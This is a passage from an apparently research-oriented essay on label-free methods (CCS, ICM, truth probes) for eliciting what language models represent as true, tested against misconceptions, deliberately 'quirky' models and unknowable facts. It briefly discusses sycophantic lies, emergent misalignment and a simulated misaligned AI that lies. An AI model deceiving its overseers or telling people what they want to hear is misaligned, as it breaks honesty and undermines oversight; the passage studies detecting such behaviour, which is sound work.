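
Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the official code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without correct labels couldn't know when to stop the search. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct, and other researchers reported similar problems. These attempts covered Alpaca and guessing a blogger's gender, so they don't test the TruthfulQA figure.

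They warn that even the methods that worked may fail in real applications "where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong". Several of the same researchers then built datasets in which some feature other than truth is salient.

### A professor's word and a politician's party

In maths tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Canavan and colleagues included a professor's answer in the prompt. The answer matched the right or the wrong solution at random, and including it did far more damage than extra punctuation or a change of tense.

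The natural reading is that more salient features do more damage. Canavan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because they inferred each feature's salience from the damage instead of measuring it separately. The professor's answer is also an awkward stand-in for a misconception, because it is evidence to a reader who isn't sure of the sum. A model that shifts towards it may be updating its estimate of what is true. In that case, the search would have found the model's own view, which the prompt had changed.

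The test on PolitiFact statements avoids this objection because nobody inserted anything into the text. In this dataset, LIAR, accuracy and political leaning were uncorrelated, and nearly every method tracked political leaning whether the prompt asked about leaning or accuracy. The result was similar for a set of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

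These results show that a feature people care about can displace the one the prompt specifies. They are weaker evidence that this happens when the model knows the truth, because a model of this size may not know whether many politicians' claims are accurate. Political leaning also appears in text differently from a misconception. People on opposite political sides contradict each other, which makes the division easy to learn, whereas almost everyone who writes about a shared misconception may agree.

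### Two remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with salient distractions. One of them, ensembling, combines many probes in the hope that truth is among the most salient features, even if it isn't the most salient one. They used 128 or 256 directions, chosen either at random or because the activations for "Yes" and "No" texts differ most along them. In one version, they add probes one at a time and reverse a new probe's votes if it disagrees with the existing ensemble on more than half the examples.

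The other remedy mixes in easy questions with known answers, in this case statements that one number is larger than another. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss plus an ordinary loss on these labelled statements. Another weights each probe in an ensemble by its accuracy on the statements.

The remedies helped in some cases, but no combination consistently performed well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the same team's summary of the work, reports that ensembles built from the directions of greatest difference were the only methods that avoided political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't help with the news comments. Training a probe on only the easy statements also didn't solve the LIAR problem.

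Neither remedy seems well suited to shared misconceptions. A majority vote among probes will reinforce popular belief if most of the probes partly reflect it. The easy statements can't separate the truth from popular belief, because people judge them correctly.

A dataset of misconceptions could also cause trouble because almost every statement in it would be false. If all the statements are false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so CCS's normalisation step should remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference in wording. Canavan and colleagues tested this on maths solutions. Surprisingly, CCS did as well or better when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set. It did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected. This asymmetry is encouraging for lists of myths, though nothing in the method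 explains it.

### Models trained to make mistakes

It is hard to be sure that a model knows the truth about a real misconception. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately training models to make mistakes. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name "Bob" did. (This Alice is unrelated to the one in the earlier experiments.) They made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve datasets. Bob's errors follow simple rules. For example, he accepts an addition result only if its first digit is one too high, and he judges a review's sentiment by whether it contains any word from a list of positive words.

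Probes trained with labels easily found the correct answers in the model's activations. They did almost as well on Bob's prompts, where the model's output was wrong, as on Alice's. The harder test was to train a probe on Alice's easy questions and apply it to Bob's hard ones, much like a developer who can check only simple cases.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob scored 0.53 on Bob's hard questions, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The share of the gap recovered is how far a probe gets from 0.53 to 0.87, so a score of 0.70 would recover half.

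| Method | Questions used for training | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation within pairs | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Direction of greatest variation within pairs | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

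The labelled probe in the top row did better, at 89%, when Bob's questions were no harder than the ones it had trained on.

The rows for CCS seriously weaken the case for label-free methods, which are attractive because they can train on every question, including those nobody can check. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers restricted it to questions that the model answers honestly and that people can verify, but 15% when they used it as its inventors intended. Even then, they needed correct labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

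CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions in a single format recovered 67% of the gap. With ten or more phrasings of the questions, this fell to about zero, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised CCS to 52%.

One result favoured label-free methods. Probes trained with labels sometimes did well on Alice's easy questions but gave Bob's answers on his hard ones, particularly in the later layers. The label-free probes, from CCS and from the direction of greatest variation, rarely did this. If they were accurate on Alice's questions, they tended to be accurate on Bob's too. Their main weakness was that they were often not very accurate on either.

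It is unclear how far this carries over to human misconceptions. The models had learned about the world before they were taught Bob's errors, and the name in the prompt marks each error. In ordinary text, misconceptions have no such marker, and a model learns them from the same documents as everything else. One of the planted errors, assuming that the biggest city in a region is its capital, resembles a mistake people make, but the models barely learned it. The scores for following Bob and following the truth were 0.89 and 0.93, too close to show which one a probe had found.

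### What truth probes do with beliefs people once held

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black came closer to real misconceptions by collecting false statements that people of some past era believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with false statements on similar topics that the same people would have rejected. If truth probes tracked what people say, the old beliefs should have scored higher.

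A probe trained on labelled true and false statements gave an average score of −1.10 to falsehoods that people once believed and −0.97 to other falsehoods. Truths that people accepted at the time averaged +0.41. Truths that people rejected at the time, such as germ theory before the 1850s, scored slightly lower than accepted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a second probe to tell the once-believed falsehoods from the others, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. So the model encodes something like "people of that time would have accepted this" separately from "this is true". This is the best evidence so far that one model can contain distinct features for human belief and truth, so a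 label-free search could find either. The results don't show which feature is more salient, because Sturgeon and colleagues used labels for both probes.

The choice of statements also made the test easier. Sturgeon and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write the list of beliefs now known to be false, so every item is one that a similar model can already identify as a mistake. They add that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether it is true. That would give the same scores, because modern text rarely asserts, for example, that the aether exists.

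The same study tested whether role-playing someone who holds false beliefs changes these probe scores. After training on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure, Llama 3.3 70B spoke in character almost every time. The scores for the figure's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the same period. More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12 and the rate of defence to 62%. A model can therefore voice a mistaken person's beliefs with little change in the probe's scores, but some training can also shift those scores.

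*Believe It or Not* (2025) went further by training models on documents that present a false fact as true. Truth probes could then rate the false version as true, especially in multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice results are hard to interpret because the probes also favoured the false version in the original model, before this training, so they may simply work badly in that format. Still, the experiment imitates an uncorrected misconception and suggests that a model trained on unanimous error may represent the error as true. Even a method that perfectly recovered what such a model represents as true would return the error.

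In a misconception case, the model must have learned the truth somehow, perhaps by reading a correction or by working it out from other facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* suggests that probes detect the truth much better when the model has read a correction. Truth directions were reliable mainly for facts the model could recall, such as which country a city is in. They emerged only in later layers when the model had to count how many cities on a list were in Germany, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to tasks that took several steps. Instructing the model to judge correctness improved transfer between factual tasks in some cases. Current probes are worst at detecting truths the model has to work out, which include those where the evidence against a misconception is scattered across the training text and nobody has put it together.

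### Why famous misconceptions are a mild test

In the experiments that most clearly divert a label-free search, the distraction is a professor's answer, a party's politics or a rule attached to the name Bob, rather than an error that many people share. Label-free methods mostly do well in the experiments that use real misconceptions, but those misconceptions are famous. Lin and colleagues gave every question in TruthfulQA a source that supports the true answer, often a Wikipedia page, so someone had already corrected each mistake in public, in the kind of text that language models train on. The benchmark has also been public since 2021, so newer models have probably trained on discussions of its questions.

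The human-belief feature may give the right answer even on a famous misconception. Much of what people write about knuckle-cracking and arthritis debunks the connection, so a feature that tracks what a well-informed writer would say is right here, as is a feature that tracks the truth. Even without the leak, ICM's success on TruthfulQA would not show which of the two it had found. The two features would give different answers only where well-informed writers are also wrong, which is where people want to use label-free methods.

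Testing that situation directly is difficult because researchers need the right answer to score the test, and by then someone has usually published it. Two partial solutions seem feasible. Researchers could use survey data like that of Macdonald and colleagues to sort misconceptions by how many people hold them, including trained people, and check whether CCS or ICM becomes less accurate as more people share the error. They could also choose beliefs that experts abandoned only recently, and use a model whose training text ends before the correction but contains the evidence for it. They would first need to confirm with a labelled probe that the model had inferred the truth. If it had, they could test whether a label-free method on the same model finds that truth or the mistaken belief stated in nearly all the training documents on the subject.

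## Would a model represent the truth of a statement that no human can judge?

When people share a misconception, the text a model learns from often still contains the truth somewhere. It doesn't contain the answer to a question on which people have no opinion, such as the melting point of a compound nobody has made. A model that has learned enough chemistry may be able to work out whether the compound melts below 100 °C, but a probe can find the answer only if the model does work it out and keeps the result in its activations in a form simple enough to read.

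### Burns's argument that it would

Burns argued in 2022 that a superhuman language model would represent the truth of such statements, much as existing models represent whether a film review is positive. The argument has three steps:

1. Imagine a prompt with many questions that the model can answer and people can't, each followed by the correct answer, and then a new question of the same kind. Burns expects the model to continue with a correct answer, because a good predictor of text continues the pattern it has seen.
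2. To do this, the model has to pick up that the answers so far are correct, and not just what a person would guess. It has to infer that the speaker is truthful and knows more than people do.
3. The evidence about the speaker is whether each answer is true. A model that keeps track of this can predict the next words better, just as it can predict the rest of a review better if it keeps track of the reviewer's opinion.

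Burns also expects the representation to be simple, perhaps a single direction, because many other features in language models are.

The prompt is a thought experiment, because nobody has the correct answers needed to write it for a real no-opinion question. For practical use, Burns suggests a prompt that makes the model assign some probability to a truthful, superhuman speaker having written the text.

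The third step also depends on the prompt, in which the truth of each answer helps to predict the next one. In an ordinary document, knowing whether an unmade compound would melt below 100 °C may not help to predict the text, because the author doesn't know and nothing else in the text depends on it. A model might therefore never work out whether the statement is true, even if it knows enough chemistry to do so. Burns allows for this by saying that either the model will represent the truth anyway, or developers can easily make it do so by adjusting the prompt or the training. He thinks it is much easier to get a model to compute whether a statement is true than to get it to output the answer.

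Some evidence for the proviso comes from questions that people can answer, where a few words in the prompt can change what a probe is able to detect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, putting "Is the following correct?" before simple facts about cities produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to these facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

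Some people reject the argument because they think a model trained only to predict human text contains nothing but simulations of human speakers. On this view, the closest thing to the model's own knowledge is a sort of average human opinion, which the model adjusts to suit each speaker. The main reply is that text records what happened as well as what people believed. A chemistry paper may report a melting point that nobody knew before the experiment, and a model that can derive the number from the compound's structure will predict that paper better than one that imitates a chemist's guess.

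### Christiano's question about decoding

Christiano agreed with Burns that the model would continue with correct answers and that, in a suitable sense, it would represent their truth. But a model's activations can contain information that is very hard to extract, so he thought the key question was how simple the decoding would be.

He compared two ways of answering questions with the model's knowledge. One is to use a direct translator, a component that truthfully reports that knowledge in human terms. The other is to use the same knowledge to give whatever answer minimises the training loss. Both give the same answers wherever the training answers are correct, so a training process that favours simple solutions will tend to produce the simpler of the two.

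If truth is a direction in the model's activations, reporting it takes only one weighted sum. But if the model's representation of the melting point is spread over thousands of activations that describe bonds and how molecules pack together, turning these into a yes or no might take a long calculation. Reporting the truth could then be the more complicated option.

In his earlier argument against rival features, Christiano assumed that truth has a very simple representation. He found this unsurprising for statements that people can judge, but was much less sure why it would hold for things that only the model understands.

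Christiano and Burns nevertheless gave similar odds. Christiano thought the hypothesis was more likely than not to be true, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put the probability at about 75–80% and guessed that Christiano's figure was around 60%. Most of Burns's probability depended on the proviso that the prompt or the training could be adjusted. Taken literally, this implies less than a 40% chance that a model would represent the truth in a readable way without any adjustment.

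### What each would accept as a test

Burns favours label-free methods partly because they are easier to test. If a method never uses human answers, nothing in its design makes it treat a question differently because people can't answer it. Success on ordinary questions is therefore some evidence that the method will also work on questions that no human can answer. Christiano's main reservation was that language models are trained on human-level text. The model may therefore treat the two kinds of question differently even if the method does not.

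He therefore wanted to know whether the methods work on systems such as Go programs, which learn without reading any true sentences. Burns agreed and said he was working on such tests. He added that his own results were weak evidence about superhuman questions, and that the field lacked good tests for them.

Christiano also wanted label-free methods to do better than asking the model directly. A model is likely to represent whatever it is about to output, so a probe that only matches the output may have found only that representation. He estimated that CCS covered about half the gap between asking the model and using a probe trained on correct labels. If the model's answers are first corrected for bias, CCS covered about a quarter of the gap, based on the averages given earlier (4 of 16.5 percentage points). Christiano added that the remaining gap is hard to interpret, because a probe trained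 on labels also learns what the task is.

Statements about the future could provide a more direct test. Burns's example of a superhuman model was one that predicts news articles from their publication dates. Researchers could record how a probe classifies statements that nobody can judge yet, then score its classifications once the outcomes are known.

### Comparing a probe with the model's own answers

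Villuri, Shaik and Doboli compared probes with model outputs in detail in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). Their probes used correct labels, so the results concern how readable the truth is but don't show whether a search without labels would find it.

In the main task, a model read a set of premises and judged whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time. Its margin, which is the score it gave "yes" minus the score it gave "no" before answering, was always above zero, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions.

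Moving the cut-off from zero to a better value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting it at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked just as well.

In the first task, a probe could often tell valid conclusions from invalid ones without the premises (AUROC 0.82), probably because some invalid ones sounded implausible. A second task avoided this problem by having the model follow an ant's moves on a grid and judge a claim about where it ended up. One pair of coordinates sounds as plausible as another, and a probe given only the claim scored 0.50.

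| Task and model size | Model's answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6 billion parameters | Always "yes" | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 8 billion parameters | 94% right when limited to "yes" or "no" | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Grid, 2–3 moves, 0.6 billion parameters | Always "yes" | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Grid, 4–6 moves, 0.6 billion parameters | Always "yes" | 0.538 | 0.581 |

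On the logic task, the model's output scores already contained most of the information the probe could extract, and the remaining gap almost vanished in the larger model. On the longer grid problems, Villuri and colleagues could get almost no information from either the probe or the output scores.

The logic results favour Burns, since they suggest that truth is simple to decode once a model has worked it out. But they give little support to the idea that models hold a large store of knowledge that only a probe can reach. The grid results leave Christiano's question open, because a linear probe can't distinguish a model that hasn't solved the problem from one that stores the solution in a complicated form. People can also check the answers to all of these problems, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

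### Two ways in which current tests may be too easy

Burns was later the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which names two disanalogies, meaning ways in which its experiments differ from the real problem.

One is "pretraining leakage". Many of the tasks used to test elicitation probably appear, at least indirectly, in the text that models learn from, since simple science questions are common on the internet. A superhuman model may instead know things that no text states, learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or by combining many sources. The study calls such knowledge latent and suggests that it may be harder to elicit. If so, a method could work well on science questions because people have already written down the answers, but fail on the melting point.

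The other is "imitation saliency". Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human judgments may reproduce them, including the mistakes. The experiments understate this danger, because the strong models had learned to predict human text, not the outputs of the weaker models that supervised them. Larger models even seemed to be worse at imitating those outputs. Imitation is mainly a problem where people hold misconceptions, and leakage where they have no opinion.

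The researchers tried to avoid leakage by using images. They took vision models that had learned from pictures without labels and trained them on labels produced by AlexNet, a weaker image classifier. The models became significantly more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that a model can have useful knowledge of categories that nobody has named for it, and that training on flawed labels can bring out that knowledge. But people already use these categories and can check the labels by looking at the images.

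Wen and colleagues considered a similar worry about ICM, that the model may have seen the test data during training. As evidence against this, they cite a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which they trained without human labels, using data that was certainly not in the model's original training text. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. This helps to rule out memorised answers but not the broader kind of leakage, because people have written a great deal about what makes a response helpful or honest.

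*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also gives some support to Burns's proviso that developers could make the truth easier to read. On a set of language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate on average, while retraining the whole model on the same labels gave 82%, so the answers were not fully readable along a single direction. When the model was first retrained on a weaker model's faulty labels, a probe then fitted with correct labels reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap.

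That approach needs informative labels, and human labels on a no-opinion question may contain almost no information. Another approach from the same study needs no labels. The researchers trained a model to predict the text of chatbot conversations, including badly rated responses, without showing it which responses people preferred. The model then learned more from a weak supervisor's ratings of such responses. A developer could similarly train a model on chemistry text before searching for its estimate of a melting point, though nobody seems to have tested this on questions that people can't answer.

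### Why a melting point is unlike a taste in poems

A label-free search can miss a feature that a model could easily detect. ICM failed on the poems about the sun, for example, even though checking for the word "sun" is trivial for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The prompt was only about which poem was better, and nothing in it suggested looking for the word.

Label-free methods may still work on facts that nobody knows, even though they fail on arbitrary preferences. Nobody can tell the model what the right answers look like in either case, but an unknown fact differs from an arbitrary preference in two ways.

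First, the wording of a factual question determines its answer. "Melts below 100 °C" means the same for a new compound as for candle wax, and a model can learn from thousands of known compounds what makes such statements true. In the poem task, "better" had a private meaning that the model had no way to discover.

Second, facts are connected to other facts. A compound's melting point is related to its structure and to how it behaves when heated, so representing the melting point can help a model predict these things. The preference for the sun affected nothing except the experimenters' own labels. ICM relies on these connections because it looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. If the model has learned the relevant chemistry, correct labels for some compounds should help it predict correct labels for others.

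The poem experiment is therefore weak evidence that unknown facts can't be elicited, but it shows that a method needs more than a feature the model can detect. The truth about a melting point might still lack salience if, for instance, the model mainly represents how closely an unfamiliar compound resembles compounds known to melt easily. Labels based on resemblance would also be consistent and easy to predict from one another, and they would often be right, which would make the errors hard to spot. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they do serious harm, because the methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers to check them against.

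### From easy questions to expert ones

A developer who has no labels for hard questions could try training a probe on easy questions and using it on the hard ones. Recent research tests how well this works, but only on questions experts can answer, because the researchers need correct answers to score the probes.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) comes closest to testing probes at expert level. It applied probes trained on simple factual statements to MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The probes worked on question answering, though less well than on logical combinations of simple statements. Textbooks also cover these subjects, so leakage may explain part of the success.

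Probes can also transfer between different kinds of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though probes trained on one type often missed it. Transfer between sycophancy and the five types was substantially better in base models than in chat models. Chat training may therefore make the truth harder to find in some cases, which complicates Burns's hope that adjusting the training will help.

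Larger models seem to make the search easier. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, and training a good probe took fewer examples on larger models. In one test, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Recognising malicious commands takes some expertise, so it is surprising that a probe trained on number comparisons transfers to it.

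Transfer is much less reliable when a question takes several steps to answer. The probes in *No Answer Needed* were trained on trivia questions and worked on every other dataset except one of school maths problems. Retraining the whole model doesn't avoid the problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions into ten difficulty levels and found that models trained on easy questions improved only to a limited extent on hard ones.

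*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that such a failure can occur even when the model represents the answer. A probe trained on statements about lists of two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The model did represent the truth about the longer lists, but along a direction that training on the shorter lists didn't find. Finding it required correct labels for the five-city statements. Predicting a melting point from a compound's structure probably takes many more steps than counting cities, and there are no such labels for a compound that nobody has made.

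## Does the lack of a human opinion make the truth easier to pick out?

Nobody can label an unknown melting point, so a probe for it is hard to train. But the same ignorance could help a developer who already has several candidate probes work out which one tracks the truth. A probe for popular belief and a probe for the truth are equally confident about the dyslexia statement. Because people have no shared belief about the melting point, the popular-belief probe should have low confidence there, while the truth probe should have high confidence.

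Burns used this difference in a plan he outlined in 2022. The plan assumes that a superhuman model represents whether such statements are true. The developer uses CCS to find one truth-like feature, then looks for another that also has a low loss but isn't correlated with the first, and repeats the search until no more turn up. Burns expected to find only a few, because on an arbitrary question it may help a model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would believe it, but rarely whether Bill Gates would believe it. The developer then tests these features on questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The feature for human belief should give an answer near 50/50, meaning "I don't know", while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer.

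Burns usually imagined one to three bits of information being missing at this last stage. One bit, the answer to a yes-no question, can halve the number of candidates, so three bits are enough to choose among eight. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't make much difference.

A reader objected that people are often confident when they shouldn't be, so the human-belief feature would be confident too. Burns replied that the developer can choose questions on which people have no real opinion.

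### One hundred questions

Suppose a developer has 100 yes-no questions. People are right about 70 of them, share a misconception about 10 and have no opinion about 20. The model has learned the correct answers to all 100.

| Questions | Number | CCS loss of the truth feature | CCS loss of the human-belief feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are right | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| People share a misconception | 10 | 0 | 0 |
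| People have no opinion | 20 | 0 | 20 × 0.25 = 5 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 5 |

On the first 80 questions, both features give confident, opposite answers to the two texts in each pair. On the last 20, the human-belief feature gives 0.5 to both texts. These answers are consistent but not confident, so each pair adds 0.25 to the loss. Burns and colleagues average the loss over all pairs, so the total of 5 becomes 0.05.

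The human-belief feature can't avoid this loss by adjusting its answers. Roger (2023) notes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that a probe that gives the same number to every text does best with 0.4, which still has a loss of 0.2 per pair and would bring the total down only to 4. A realistic truth probe that gave 0.95 and 0.05 on every question would have a total of 0.25. The model doesn't need to know all 20 unknown answers for there to be a gap. Each one it knows widens the gap by up to 0.25, and both features are equally uncertain on the others.

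ICM has to label every example true or false, so it can't record "I don't know". Labels that follow human belief would be arbitrary on the 20 unknown questions, and the model could predict them only by chance. In the scoring rule of Wen and colleagues, these arbitrary labels would contribute 20·ln 0.5 ≈ −13.9 to the mutual predictability. If the model predicts each correct label with a probability of 0.95, the correct labels contribute 20·ln 0.95 ≈ −1.0. With α = 50, the correct labels would score about 640 points higher.

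If the developer leaves out the 20 unknown questions, the two features tie again. Both have a CCS loss of zero, and under ICM they score the same if popular mistakes are as predictable as correct answers. With the unknown questions included, the developer can identify the truth feature and then use its answers to help correct the 10 misconceptions.

ICM might do this in a single search. Correct labels on 20 facts that no human knows suggest a labeller who knows more than people do, and the model may predict that such a labeller also avoids popular mistakes. The correct labels for the misconceptions would then be easier to predict than the popular ones.

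With CCS, the developer has to rely on one feature to cover both melting points and dyslexia. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) casts doubt on whether one feature can. It compared labelled truth probes from different datasets and found that most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks where their directions were similar. "Orthogonal" is an overstatement, since Roger considers even 0.4 quite large in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the plan still has a problem if probes don't transfer between tasks. The developer would be safer choosing unknown questions from the same field as the suspected misconceptions, such as the results of reading studies that nobody has run yet.

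### People guess

The example assumes that the human-belief feature is at 0.5 when people have no opinion. But people who have to answer will guess, and a model that predicts their answers may represent those guesses. Wen and colleagues' annotators did little better than chance at spotting the man's blog post, yet their labels were perfectly consistent. A feature that predicts human guesses with full confidence would have a CCS loss of zero on all 100 questions.

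How much this matters depends on whether people tend to guess the same answer. Suppose the feature's output for each text is the share of people who would guess that the text is true.

| Share of people making the same guess | Outputs for the two texts | Loss per question | Loss on 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
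| 100% | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A truth probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.05 on these 20 questions, so it still narrowly beats a guess that 90% of people share. But a model's answer is probably less confident for a difficult melting point than for whether cats are mammals. If the truth probe gave 0.85 and 0.15, its loss would be 0.45, and the test would pick the guesses.

A developer could also help by surveying people and keeping only the questions on which their guesses split evenly. The survey would have to include specialists, since a model may represent a chemist's guess separately from a layperson's, and chemists often share a hunch about how an unfamiliar compound behaves. But removing every question on which specialists share a hunch may leave mostly questions that the model can't answer either.

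On the blog posts, however, ICM was about 80% accurate, the same as training on correct labels, so it can't simply have reproduced the annotators' guesses.

### Simulated agents that know more than people

Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to simulate both people and non-human agents. Some of the non-human agents could be superhuman and know things that no human knows. A feature that represents such an agent's beliefs would give a confident answer about the melting point and would pass the "I don't know" test.

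A feature that gives the right answers to the unknown questions could still be wrong about the misconceptions. Suppose a simulated agent knows all of chemistry but shares the popular belief about dyslexia. If it made all 10 of the popular mistakes in the example and was right about everything else, it would be confident on all 100 questions and have a CCS loss of zero. The unknown questions therefore rule out a feature that has no answer where people have none, but not one that combines superhuman knowledge with human mistakes.

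Farquhar and his co-authors give a reason why a model might represent something like this agent, contrived as it may seem. When reasoning about a claim, it helps to imagine what would follow if one were wrong about it. A capable model might therefore simulate an agent almost identical to itself that is mistaken only about that claim.

Burns had considered one non-human rival, a feature for what a misaligned AI would say, and suggested a separate test for it. Suppose a developer has found this feature and the one for the model's own belief, but doesn't know which is which. The simulated AI lies exactly where the two disagree. Because lying is deliberate, the simulation should internally represent when it is lying, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from its representations than from those of the honest feature. This test might expose a liar, but it doesn't help with an agent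 that is sincerely mistaken, because such an agent has no lies to represent.

There is some evidence on how models store characters' beliefs, though only for human characters. In role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, what the model said changed far more than its truth scores did, which suggests that a model keeps a character's beliefs mostly separate from its own. The separation wasn't complete, because when a model played a historical figure, truth scores held up better for falsehoods the figure would have believed than for falsehoods the figure would have rejected. When a system prompt described the character, this happened for all 15 historical characters in the experiments.

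They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model misbehave much more broadly. This training changed the truth direction itself. In Llama 3.3 70B, the directions before and after had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, and the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. On the same scale, role-play training had raised the scores of a historical figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. So training can shift what a model represents as true, and a developer who had identified the right feature might have to identify it again.

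The list of candidates can also depend on the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues ran their label-free methods on TruthfulQA with three prompts. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with a plain question about whether an answer was true. It improved with an added instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths, especially for k-means and the method based on the direction of greatest variation. This happened whether or not the prompt attributed the instruction to a professor. The differences were less systematic on other models. A developer who searched under a single prompt might never find the feature that avoids misconceptions, but searching under many prompts would lengthen the list.

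### Twenty probes or one feature?

Roger ran a search much like the one in Burns's plan. After CCS found a probe, he ran it again, requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to the first, and repeated this until he had 20 probes. Accuracy fell only slightly along the way. On UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe was right 92% of the time and the second 91%.

Burns's one to three bits are enough to choose among at most eight candidates. Choosing one of 20 probes would take between four and five bits. Roger argued that the true number of bits is at least 20, because combinations of good probes are often good probes themselves. If each of the 20 probes can be either in or out of the combination, there are 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million.

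In principle the number could be far higher. If a model stored each of 100 unrelated facts along its own axis, a linear probe could reverse its answer on any of them independently, and all 2¹⁰⁰ probes would be perfectly consistent. Real models probably don't store facts like this, but they may store groups of related claims, such as those one political party accepts, and a probe could combine those groups in many ways.

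The "I don't know" test is of little help with a list this long. It removes candidates that are unsure about the unknown questions, but it can't distinguish between two candidates that are confident and disagree.

Burns replied that Roger's probes may be different directions without being different features. He cared how many of them sort statements differently. Suppose a model places every true statement at the point (1, 1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, −1). A probe could read any one of the three coordinates and sort the statements perfectly. The three probes would be perpendicular but would always give the same answers. More generally, if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many planes will separate them.

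Later work on probes contains examples of this. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three standard methods to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. Their peak accuracies were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, but each method found a different direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) treats truth as a set of perpendicular directions, where any positive mixture of them strengthens the concept.

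Burns also found another of Roger's results encouraging. Roger averaged the activations of true statements and of false ones, then removed the direction connecting the two averages. After that, neither CCS nor a probe trained with labels could do better than chance. Burns thought this suggested there was only one truth-like feature. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reader of Roger's post got the same result from artificial data with two independent dimensions that each predicted the answer. Once both groups have the same average, a linear probe usually can't separate them, however many features there were.

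The bigger problem with Burns's reply is that Roger used questions people can answer, such as whether a film review is positive. He also kept only the datasets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. A truth feature and a human-belief feature would sort these questions almost identically. High accuracy alone guarantees a lot of agreement, because two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time must agree on at least 83% of the questions. Roger's 20 probes could therefore be one feature, or several that differ only on misconceptions and on questions nobody can answer.

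A developer could find out, without any correct answers, by running all 20 probes on those other questions and counting how often they agree. If the probes fell into two or three groups, Burns's estimate would look about right. If they all disagreed, the developer would need far more information than the test provides.

### Confidence without knowledge

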